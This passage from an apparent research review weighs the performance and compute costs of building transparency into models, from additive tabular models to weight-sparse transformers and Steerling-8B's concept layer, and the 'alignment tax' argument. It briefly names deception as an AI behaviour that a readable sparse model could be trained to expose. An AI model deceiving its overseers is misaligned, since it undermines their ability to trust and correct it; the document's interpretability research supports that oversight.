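In the study, GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the standard method, but it took up to about 100 times as long to train and its predictions were slightly worse.

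### Adding an unconstrained baseline

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This claim is modest because a trade-off that isn't strict could still exist on most datasets.

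*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that compared the two model types on a total of 430 datasets, and examines whether dataset properties explain the difference in performance. Neither type was consistently better. When performance was measured by how well models rank cases, additive models did better on datasets with 350 rows or fewer in studies up to about 2017, and neural networks did slightly better on datasets with at least 2,800 rows in studies up to about 2015. Later studies showed no clear difference at any size. For two other performance measures, the review found no clear evidence that the number of rows or columns mattered.

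In Doohan and colleagues' main analyses, differences between papers accounted for 76% to 97% of the variance that the recorded properties left unexplained. This could mean that how researchers prepare data and tune models matters more than table size. It could also reflect unrecorded properties, since datasets in the same paper tend to be similar. Many of the networks were also weak competitors. Of those whose depth was known, 70% had only one hidden layer.

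TabArena, a public benchmark with a regularly updated leaderboard, includes stronger competitors. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including EBM and LightGBM, on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. Both EBM and LightGBM are boosted-tree models, which add up many decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, but each tree in EBM can use only one input or one pair of inputs. Comparing the two therefore comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the additive constraint.

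TabArena rates models by how often they beat one another. After the researchers tuned each model and averaged several versions of it, LightGBM was among the top three and EBM was not in the top four. This suggests that the additive constraint tends to reduce performance, but it doesn't show by how much, because a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion may also be out of date, since they first published it in September 2024 and unconstrained models have improved a lot since then. Tabular foundation models are networks already trained on many tables, and they can make predictions for a new table from its example rows. Erickson and colleagues found that these models were the strongest on small datasets, where additive models had seemed most competitive. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a newer foundation model, gives a leaderboard of 99 methods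 on the same 51 datasets. The leader, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6% of its comparisons with default settings. Each stronger competitor widens the performance gap between an additive model and the best unconstrained model, even if the additive model stays the same.

Dataset properties also affect which unconstrained model is best. The article *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* recommends boosted trees for fairly small datasets with many categorical columns and for binary classification tasks with more than 44,000 rows. It recommends foundation models for classification datasets in which less than 15% of the columns are categorical. Predicting the performance cost from a dataset's properties therefore requires predicting the scores of both the readable model and the best unconstrained model.

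### Noise and near-equally good models

Cynthia Rudin has long argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she urged people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she says that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes.

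One of her examples is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and records of underground cables, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Engineers could also read the simple model and point out problems in the data, which made the final predictions more accurate.

Rudin thinks people often see a trade-off because they compare complex models with readable ones that are too simple. A linear model has to raise or lower the predicted risk of reoffending steadily with age, while an additive model can let it fall and then level off. Billa and colleagues' regression results support this, since EBM clearly beat the linear models. Rudin also sees "a world of difference" between CART and optimised trees, but in Billa and colleagues' experiments the optimised trees from GOSDT were no more accurate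 than ordinary ones. Their settings favoured small trees, which may have limited GOSDT's accuracy.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose a reason why simple models do well on noisy data. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose training error is within $\theta$ of the lowest error in that class:

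$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest $\hat L$. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class in this set.

The explanation has four steps. First, noise in the labels makes each model's error vary more from one sample to another. Second, this makes models that fit the training data well more likely to do worse on new data. Third, researchers see this when they test on held-out data, so they switch to simpler models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the best tree depth fell. Fourth, simpler model classes have higher Rashomon ratios, because making trees deeper adds many more bad trees than good ones. With so many good models available, some are likely to be even simpler.

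A small calculation shows how noise affects the gap. Suppose a complex model gets 5% of cases wrong and a simple one gets 10% wrong, and then 20% of the labels flip at random. A model with error $e$ now has error

$$e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)e$$

where $\rho$ is the share of flipped labels. The two errors become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. At the same time, it becomes harder to measure. With 500 test cases, the standard error of the complex model's accuracy rises from about 1.0 to 1.9 points.

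The gap doesn't disappear, however, because with enough data researchers could still find the complex model and show that it is better. Noise removes the rest of the advantage only if it makes the complex model too hard to learn from the available examples, so sample size should matter as well as noise.

A high Rashomon ratio doesn't show that readable models are competitive either. Semenova and colleagues compare each model with the best in its own class, so a class of equally poor models would have a ratio of 1. The evidence that simple models can compete comes from the third step, where researchers test them on new data. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, in which they added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets and the number of near-best trees rose on average.

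The ratio is also hard to calculate for large models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests comparing different algorithms instead. If many of them perform about equally well on a dataset, the set of good models may be large enough to include a simple one. This comparison takes only a few quick training runs, but the paper offers the link between similar performance and simple models as a hypothesis.

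Having many good models has a drawback for transparency. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that additive models with similar accuracy can show clearly different patterns in their curves. Noise may therefore reduce the performance lost by using a readable model but make it harder to know which explanation to trust.

The large benchmarks don't test the effect of noise well. Billa and colleagues' closest measure of noise is the error from copying the most similar row, but this error also reflects abrupt changes and sparse data. It barely affected the ranking of methods, apart from the nearest-neighbour one. They also removed synthetic datasets, many of which came from exact physics equations, and Erickson and colleagues excluded data generated by deterministic formulas. Both collections therefore leave out many of the noise-free tables where, by Rudin's argument, the gaps could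 be largest.

### Why the argument doesn't extend to raw images, sound and text

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. She regards computer vision and language as mostly free of noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that very complex networks dominate in both. Tables also differ from images in that a column such as age means something by itself, while a single pixel means almost nothing, and this difference may matter more than noise.

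An edge in an image, for example, appears where two neighbouring pixels differ, whichever one is brighter. If each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, knowing one pixel doesn't help predict whether there is an edge. As with the product of inputs between $-1$ and 1 in the table above, a sum of curves does no better than guessing. Pairwise terms would solve this case, but recognising a chair depends on many pixels at once.

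Sound has the same problem. A sum of curves over the points of a sound wave can measure loudness, but pitch depends on how points at different times relate. Text is less clear-cut because a word carries more meaning than a pixel. In Friedman and colleagues' tests, adding up the evidence from separate words was enough for film reviews but not for identifying question types.

Noise alone wouldn't make simple models competitive on such data. A patient's five-year survival is highly uncertain even with a perfect scan, so many networks might predict it about equally well from the scan. A model that adds up one curve per pixel would probably still do much worse. This is consistent with Rudin's argument, which also requires that simple models can approximate the complex ones closely enough.

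Developers can sometimes meet this requirement by first turning the image into a table. This worked for Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck for knee X-rays because its few named concepts contained nearly all the information needed for the prediction.

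## What do the constraints cost a general language model, and does the cost grow with scale?

A general language model has to do many kinds of task, from closing brackets to recalling names, so it is a broader test of a transparency constraint than a single table or set of photographs. Two projects have reported very different results. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as unconstrained models, while the concept layer that Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built into Steerling-8B caused only a small loss in performance.

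The difference is mainly because weight sparsity restricts every layer of the network, while the concept layer restricts only the last step and lets information bypass it through an unnamed route. The performance loss from the concept layer didn't grow over the range of compute that Guide Labs tested, but that range was narrow. Nobody has measured how the performance loss from weight sparsity changes with model size.

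### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code written by other language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they did the same for the biases and token embeddings. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. They applied a less strict limit to activations, allowing at most a quarter to be nonzero at each point in the network.

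They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a program. For example, `.add` should follow the name of a variable that holds a set, and `+=` should follow one that holds text. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the model does depend on it.

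### Closing quotation marks and counting brackets

The circuit that closes a quotation has 9 connections. Of the two neurons that recognise the opening mark, the quote detector is positive at either kind of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head carries the type to the place where the quotation ends. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head's output there is

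$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}$$

where $q$ is a number from the current position, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are numbers from each earlier position $j$, and $a_j$ is the share of attention that position gets. The quote detector supplies $k_j$ and the quote type supplies $v_j$. Suppose $qk_j$ is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The mark then gets 94% of the attention, so the output is close to its type. A positive output makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one makes it write a single mark.

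Closing a list of numbers is harder because a list inside another list needs two closing brackets instead of one, so the model has to distinguish the two cases. The circuit first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then gives all earlier tokens equal attention, so its output is the share of them that are opening brackets. A second head makes the model predict two closing brackets when this share is above a threshold.

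A share is a poor substitute for a count, as the following invented numbers show for a threshold of 0.07.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share | Closing brackets written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (wrong) |

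Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The weakness therefore doesn't come from sparsity, and sparse and ordinary models may well solve the task in the same way.

### How readability varies with the task

The three circuits the researchers examined by hand differ in how cleanly they separate from the rest of the model. The table counts all the connections of each circuit's main parts, including those that other tasks use. A circuit whose main parts have fewer connections should be easier to find by reading the weights alone.

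| Task | What the model has to track | Connections | Could someone find the circuit without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a quotation | Which of two marks opened it | 41 | Probably |
| Recall a variable's type | Which value belongs to the name | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Close a list | How deeply the list is nested | 283 | Probably not |

The bracket figure leaves out 59 neurons and channels, with 1,217 connections, that Gao and colleagues omitted from their description. They chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each still took about a day's work. In circuits for more complex tasks, they often found one concept spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

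The strength of some features also carries information. A quotation is either single or double, but the signal for nesting depth has three meaningful levels, one each for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. A reader has to explain each level, not just know when the signal is on. The sample is too small to establish a rule, but readability seems to fall when a task needs graded quantities or several steps of lookup.

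*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* measures readability without choosing tasks in advance. It switches off one weight, finds the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule must cover at most half the text. The weight passes if restoring it only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed reliably on new text.

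| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (an ordinary model) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and were trained on the same stories. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a rule, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had none. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, which only allows rules that refer to nearby tokens. Most successful rules described a single token, such as a two-digit number, and none described a lasting condition, such as being inside an open quotation. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

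### How much of the cost is hardware

Gao and colleagues don't say how much of their estimate of 100 to 1,000 times comes from multiplying by zeros and how much comes from the limits on what a sparse model can express. A rough calculation suggests that the zeros could account for a large part. If a matrix has a million weights and only 1,000 are nonzero, a chip that treats it as an ordinary matrix does 1,000 times as many multiplications as it needs to. A program that skips the zeros does only the 1,000 useful ones, but on an H100 it has to use circuits that are about 16 times slower, so the waste in this step falls from a factor of 1,000 to about 16.

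By the same figures, skipping zeros should save time when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it saved time only below 1%, so real programs lose more speed than calculated.

Training is harder to speed up than running the trained model, because the method calculates updates even for weights that are set to zero. It also stores running averages for every weight, and early attempts to keep only the most important averages made the models worse. Gao and colleagues think these problems can be solved.

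The capacity cost is the part of the cost that would remain even on an ideal chip that skipped zero weights with no overhead. You could measure it by dividing the number of nonzero weights in a sparse model by the number of weights in an ordinary model with the same loss. Gao and colleagues don't report this ratio, but they do show that widening a network without adding nonzero weights lowered its loss and shrank its circuits, because the same number of connections could go in more positions. This fits Adler and Shavit's result on wide, sparse networks.

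### A concept layer at the end of an ordinary transformer

Steerling-8B has 32 transformer layers, which turn the text into a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers for each token. An ordinary model would pass $h$ straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first writes it as a sum,

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat k$ combines directions for 33,732 named concepts, $\hat u$ combines directions for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual channel. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time. Since the output layer is linear, the score it gives to any possible token is exactly the sum of a named, an unnamed and a residual part.

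The residual is defined as $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, so $\bar h$ equals $h$. In use, the layer therefore divides the vector into labelled pieces and passes on the same total. Any constraint on the model comes from training, which randomly drops the residual, replaces some predicted concepts with their correct labels, and penalises errors in predicting which concepts are present.

Madsen and colleagues trained two smaller models, one with the residual and one without, each with about 1.5 billion parameters in the transformer. The model without the residual had a higher loss throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the other model. Guessing among the four endings would score 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the gain over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how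 the loss would grow at larger scale.

This loss occurred even though the model still had three unnamed concepts for every named one. A language model that used only the named concepts would probably do much worse, though Madsen and colleagues didn't report testing one. Most of the named concepts are topics, and software assigned them to whole passages of roughly 150 to 250 tokens. A model can't predict whether the next digit is 4 or 7 just from knowing that a passage is about arithmetic. The named concepts are incomplete because they omit much of what determines the next word.

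In an earlier post from the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) give the formula without a residual and say that every prediction must go through concepts. Yet they found that models with and without the concept layer had almost the same average score on five benchmarks. If those models really had no residual, this result is hard to reconcile with the later test.

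### The scaling comparison

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models to measure how much the concept layer reduces performance at different model sizes. One family predicted the next token, as most language models do. Another used diffusion, in which the model fills in hidden tokens, sometimes several in the same block. The other two added the concept layer to these designs, one to each.

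For next-token models, the best loss at each compute budget $C$ fell as $C^{-0.060}$ without the concept layer and as $C^{-0.070}$ with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were $-0.053$ and $-0.072$. Ten times the compute therefore lowered loss by 11% to 13% for the ordinary models and by about 15% for the concept models. On these fits, the gap between the two narrows as models grow.

Madsen and colleagues call the difference a small, fixed offset in the exponents and warn against reading too much into the steeper curves. The concept list is the same size in every model, so the concept layer holds 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The large share makes the smallest concept models perform unusually poorly for their compute, and the curve looks steep because this disadvantage shrinks with scale. Once it is gone, the gap could stay constant, keep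 shrinking or start to grow.

The comparison covers too narrow a range of compute to show whether the performance cost grows with scale. Madsen and colleagues say it covers three orders of magnitude, but the budgets they list span a factor of about 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the concept models, and these ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest concept-model budget in the comparison, and they trained no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so the performance cost at that size is an extrapolation.

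A curve fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, moderately close to the actual 2.72. A simple power law predicted 2.25. Developers can therefore roughly forecast a concept model's loss, but the forecast doesn't show how much lower the loss would have been without the concepts. The fitted floors for next-token models, meaning the losses that no amount of compute can get below, don't settle this either, because the data barely constrain the concept model's floor. The fitted floor is 1.86 nats without concepts and 1.19 with them, which would make the concept model better given enough compute, but the 90% interval for the concept model's floor runs from about 0.5 to 1.6.

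Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity.

### Results by task, and why they are hard to read

Only the benchmark scores for Steerling-8B differ by task. Madsen and colleagues compared the model with LLaMA2 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 1 7B, LLaDA 8B, LLaMA3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model.

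| Test | Steerling-8B | LLaDA 8B | Average of the six peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 75.9% | 73.6% | 79.0% |
| Plausible endings (HellaSwag) | 70.3% | 70.5% | 77.7% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 64.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 52.3% | 45.9% | 54.4% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 46.4% | 65.9% | 58.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.4% | 70.3% | 43.9% |
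| Harder mathematics (Math) | 8.0% | 31.4% | 16.9% |
| Average | 51.6% | 61.8% | 57.8% |

Steerling-8B performs about as well as LLaDA on common sense and school science, but scores about 20 points lower on exams and more than 20 points lower on mathematics. The training history suggests that these gaps in knowledge and exact reasoning have causes other than the concept layer.

Just over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the main training run were mathematics or code, and the model scored 14.0% on GSM8K after it. The researchers then continued training for 10 billion tokens on several mixtures of data. A mixture that was half mathematics raised the score to 44.1%, while an all-code mixture lowered it to 8.6%. The concept layer was present throughout, so changing the amount of mathematics in the data can move this score by 30 points with the constraint unchanged. Scores on two code-writing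 tests also rose during the full second stage of training, from 4.9% to 8.5% and from 0.4% to 11.0%, but stayed low.

The exam score has a different explanation, which is the training schedule. Late in the main run, the schedule hid most of the words in each text, and accuracy on MMLU fell by about a quarter from its peak. After ten billion more tokens of training, accuracy reached 41.6% when the share of hidden words varied evenly, but only 28.0% when the schedule kept hiding most of them.

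Steerling-8B's overall average is higher than those of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where they score 13.1% and 17.4%. Without that test, both lead Steerling-8B by one to two points. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a harder set of six tests, about 12 points below the average of five peers. The peers also differ in compute and data, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of the concept layer.

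### How much of the computation each constraint binds

The two constraints restrict very different amounts of the network.

| | Weight-sparse transformer | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What the constraint restricts | Nearly all the weights, in every layer | The vector that the last layer passes to the output |
| Ways around it | A readable table of which token follows which | Unnamed concepts and a residual channel |
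| What remains hard to read | Weights with several uses, and large circuits | All 32 transformer layers, the unnamed concepts and the residual |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | A small gap in loss |

A weight-sparse transformer has to use only a few connections to store the type of opening quotation mark, find it again and copy it to close the quotation. Steerling-8B's transformer layers can do the same work in any way, including through superposition. The model only has to express the result as a sum of concepts, and the residual can hold whatever the concepts don't capture.

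Comparisons within each project support this explanation, because they vary a constraint's strictness but not its type. When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed, their models got worse at predicting code and their circuits became smaller. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that Drori's sparse model, which keeps an ordinary output layer, balances performance and readability better than a fully sparse one. In Guide Labs' experiments, closing off the residual turned a small loss into a large one.

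A small loss in performance doesn't establish how readable a model is, either. In another of Madsen and colleagues' tests, two small models performed equally well, but one was trained with correct concept labels for longer. A language model rated how well the words each concept favoured matched the concept's name, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model trained with the labels for longer scored about 3.7, and the other about 2.6.

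The size of the residual is also a poor measure of its importance. In Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to each token's score, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%. These percentages measure how large the contributions are, not how often they change the answer, and the 87.6% doesn't separate named concepts from unnamed ones.

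### What happens as models grow

For weight sparsity, Gao and colleagues give one range for the compute multiplier and don't show how it changes with model size. Their experiments give mixed evidence about scaling. Widening the network improved both performance and readability, but they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case the penalty for requiring one would keep growing.

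A sparse model can be trained alongside an ordinary one, with simple translators between their activations at each layer, so that the working model doesn't lose performance to sparsity. In a first test, Gao and colleagues changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Explaining all of a capable model's behaviour this way would still take far too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse model on one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

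In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), Guide Labs reports that, by its own measures, the concept layer became more readable with scale. Models with more parameters detected the named concepts more accurately and kept them more distinct from the unnamed ones. With more training text, the words each concept made more likely matched its name better. A company that wants a readable model therefore has to decide how to divide its compute between model size and training data, and no single division is best for every measure.

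The forecasts for separation are less reliable than the post suggests. It reports that Steerling-8B separated named from unnamed concepts better than predicted, which is true of the curve based on compute alone. That curve predicted an overlap score of 2.16, and the actual score was 1.55 (lower is better). The more detailed curve, based on parameters and data, predicted 0.62, so the model did worse than that forecast. Training it to follow instructions raised the score to 2.86. All these measures describe only the concept layer, so they can't show whether the 32 layers beneath it become easier or harder to understand as the model grows.

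### What nobody has measured by task

Gao and colleagues come closest to reporting results by task. They compare the losses of sparse and ordinary models on individual tokens and find that largely the same tokens are hard for both. The two models' losses correlate about as strongly as those of two ordinary models that differ only in random seed. This suggests that sparsity makes the model worse fairly evenly, without creating new weaknesses.

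But a correlation can miss a drop in performance that is concentrated in a few tokens. If the sparse model did slightly worse on every token and much worse on the 1% that are rare names, the correlation would hardly change. The training text was also Python code, which barely tests recall of facts about the world. The 20 tasks don't show whether the drop is concentrated either, because the researchers pruned each circuit to the same loss, so differences between tasks appeared in circuit size rather than performance.

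Guide Labs has already trained pairs of models with and without the concept layer at several sizes, but Madsen and colleagues compare their overall loss, and Ismail and colleagues compare their average score on five benchmarks. An average can hide a large drop on one test if scores on the others rise slightly. All five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of common sense or science, so they don't cover mathematics, code or recall without answer options. Scoring the same pairs on each of those tasks separately would show where the concept layer harms performance, and comparing the results across sizes would show whether the harm grows with scale.

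## What follows for the argument that transparent systems cannot compete?

Large figures, such as the compute multiplier of at least 100 for weight-sparse transformers, support a common argument against building transparency into AI systems:

1. A structural transparency constraint makes a system perform worse, or makes it more expensive to train and run.
2. Developers who skip the constraint therefore gain an advantage over those who accept it.
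3. Few developers will give up that advantage voluntarily, so the most capable systems, where transparency matters most, will go without it.

The argument is strong against constraining everything a leading general-purpose model does, but much weaker against constraining only the tasks where transparency reduces performance slightly. How much this narrower constraint helps depends on whether those tasks include the dangerous ones and whether developers can separate those tasks from the rest. Developers can also leave a model unconstrained and try to interpret it after training, so a constraint has to offer a benefit that this approach doesn't.

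### Where the argument comes from

The forum entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it pursue the goals people intend) instead of building an unaligned one. Citing an April 2020 talk, it credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses. People can get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate. Or they can reduce it, for example by advancing algorithms that are easier to align. The performance lost to a transparency constraint is one possible part of the tax, and applying the constraint only to tasks where that loss is small would be a way to reduce it.

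*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A training method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A compute multiplier mainly threatens training competitiveness, and a developer with enough money or time can overcome it. A strict concept bottleneck that omits something important threatens performance competitiveness, because more compute can't supply the missing information.

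Transparency could also help a team keep its lead. In one proposal Hubinger analyses, overseers inspect the model at intervals during training. He points out that this method could be uncompetitive if training rarely produces models transparent enough to pass inspection. In that case, a transparency constraint that slows ordinary training might still save time overall.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) gives his own interpretation of how Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, thought about competition. Olah mostly agreed with the writer Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents, which take actions themselves, would be more competitive by default. His alternative was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a model only to make predictions, study its insides to learn what it had discovered about the world, and then decide what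 to do themselves. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, but the largest group of developers might be able to stick with them for quite some time if it had very good interpretability tools and a strong lead.

Olah also had reasons to doubt that readable models must be worse. Researchers who understand why a model works might design better ones, although he left open whether their designs would beat automated search. He also expected models to become easier to read as they improved, up to about human level, because weaker models lack the capacity for complete concepts and form confused ones instead. Past that level, he expected their concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people.

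*Interpretability Isn't Free* makes a narrower version of the claim that transparency reduces performance, predicting a loss when model size and architecture stay fixed. A response to the post suggests that interpretability might not reduce performance, because modules with clear interfaces could make it easier for the parts of a model to coordinate and so help training escape poor solutions.

### A workload with cheap and expensive parts

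Suppose a share $w_i$ of a system's compute goes to tasks of type $i$, and a constraint multiplies the compute for those tasks by $m_i$. The multiplier for the whole workload is then

$$M = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

In an invented example, 80% of the workload needs 1.05 times as much compute under the constraint, and the other 20% needs 100 times as much. Constraining everything multiplies total compute by $0.8 \times 1.05 + 0.2 \times 100$, or about 21. Constraining only the first 80% multiplies it by $0.8 \times 1.05 + 0.2$, or 1.04.

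| What the developer constrains | Share of the workload | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1 |
| The cheap part | 80% | 1.04 |
| The cheap part and a twentieth of the expensive part | 81% | 2.03 |
| Everything | 100% | 20.84 |

The most compute-intensive fifth of the work accounts for 96% of the compute in the last row, so readers can learn almost nothing about the other four fifths from the overall multiplier of 21. A company that would never accept a 21-fold increase in compute might accept the 4% increase from constraining only those four fifths. Beyond that, each additional 1% of the workload that the developer constrains adds about as much compute as the whole unconstrained system used.

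The calculation covers only the compute for running the system. A developer who constrains part of the workload may also have to train a second model for it, though the extra training matters less the more often people use the model. The workload can also change. If customers move from sorting documents to delegating research projects, more of the workload will consist of tasks that need a lot of extra compute under the constraint. The developer can still constrain the other tasks with very little extra compute, but they make up less of what the system does.

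### Is the dangerous work also the expensive work?

Constraining 80% of the work may address much less than 80% of the risk. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute notes that companies often deploy AI systems as agents on open-ended tasks, and that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of the task. Its examples of high-stakes settings are critical national infrastructure, AI safety research and financial services. An agent that looks for weaknesses in a bank's software has to recall many rare details, combine them over several steps and use ideas that nobody has put on a list. In theory and in small experiments, constraints reduce performance more on tasks with these properties. Classifying film reviews requires far less of this, and misclassifying one does little harm. So the tasks on which transparency constraints reduce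 performance most are probably also the more dangerous ones, although nobody has measured how closely the two are related.

One reply is that transparency constraints barely reduce performance on some high-stakes decisions. Rudin's argument about noisy tabular data covers decisions on crime and health, and the concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays did slightly better than an ordinary network. This is a good reason to use readable models for such decisions, but it doesn't show that a transparent general-purpose agent could compete.

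Checking work can also be easier than doing it, so an opaque model could write a payment order and a readable one could decide whether to release the money. This approach worked for Skirzyński and colleagues' Sudoku checker, which had a complete list of things to check, but nobody has such a list for harmful actions. Finding a hidden flaw in a program can also take as much knowledge as writing the program. In that case, making the checker readable would reduce its performance as much as making the original model readable.

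Developers could also apply the constraint to only a small part of the dangerous work, as Gao and colleagues suggest doing for deception. In the example above, covering a twentieth of the compute-heavy part roughly doubles the total compute, which a company might accept for a system that controls a power grid. But the developers have to know in advance which part to cover, and they would miss a model that caused harm in some other way. Together, these replies support putting readable checks around an opaque system, but they don't show how to make the capable part transparent while keeping the system competitive.

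### From compute to months

A developer who can't buy $M$ times as much compute can wait until it becomes affordable. Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer can use, adjusted for how much better algorithms make use of it. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the delay in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}$$

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. It also estimated that better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a factor of nearly three a year. Multiplying four by three gives a combined growth factor of about 12 a year. Both trends may have changed since, so the table also includes a slower and a faster rate.

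| Compute multiplier | Delay if $g = 4$ | Delay if $g = 12$ | Delay if $g = 36$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 10 days | 6 days | 4 days |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 21 | 26 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 40 months | 22 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 60 months | 33 months | 23 months |

A recent decision by Anthropic helps put these delays in proportion. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's announcement that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

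At 12-fold annual growth, six weeks corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.3. By Hubinger's test of training competitiveness, a company three months ahead of its rivals could accept a multiplier of up to about 1.9, and one 6 to 12 months ahead could accept 3.5 to 12. A concept layer like the one in Steerling-8B might fit within these limits if its performance loss stays small at larger scale, but a multiplier of 100 would exceed them all. The six weeks may also overstate what Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computers for later stages of training anyway.

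The conversion depends on several assumptions:

- The multiplier is the same at every scale, which nobody has tested for weight sparsity.
- Constrained models benefit from new algorithms as much as ordinary ones do. They might benefit more, since few people have worked on training them, or less, if the improvements rely on dense blocks of arithmetic.
- The constraint applies to the whole training run. The multipliers of 1.04 and 21 in the workload example become delays only if training compute divides between cheap and expensive tasks in the same way.
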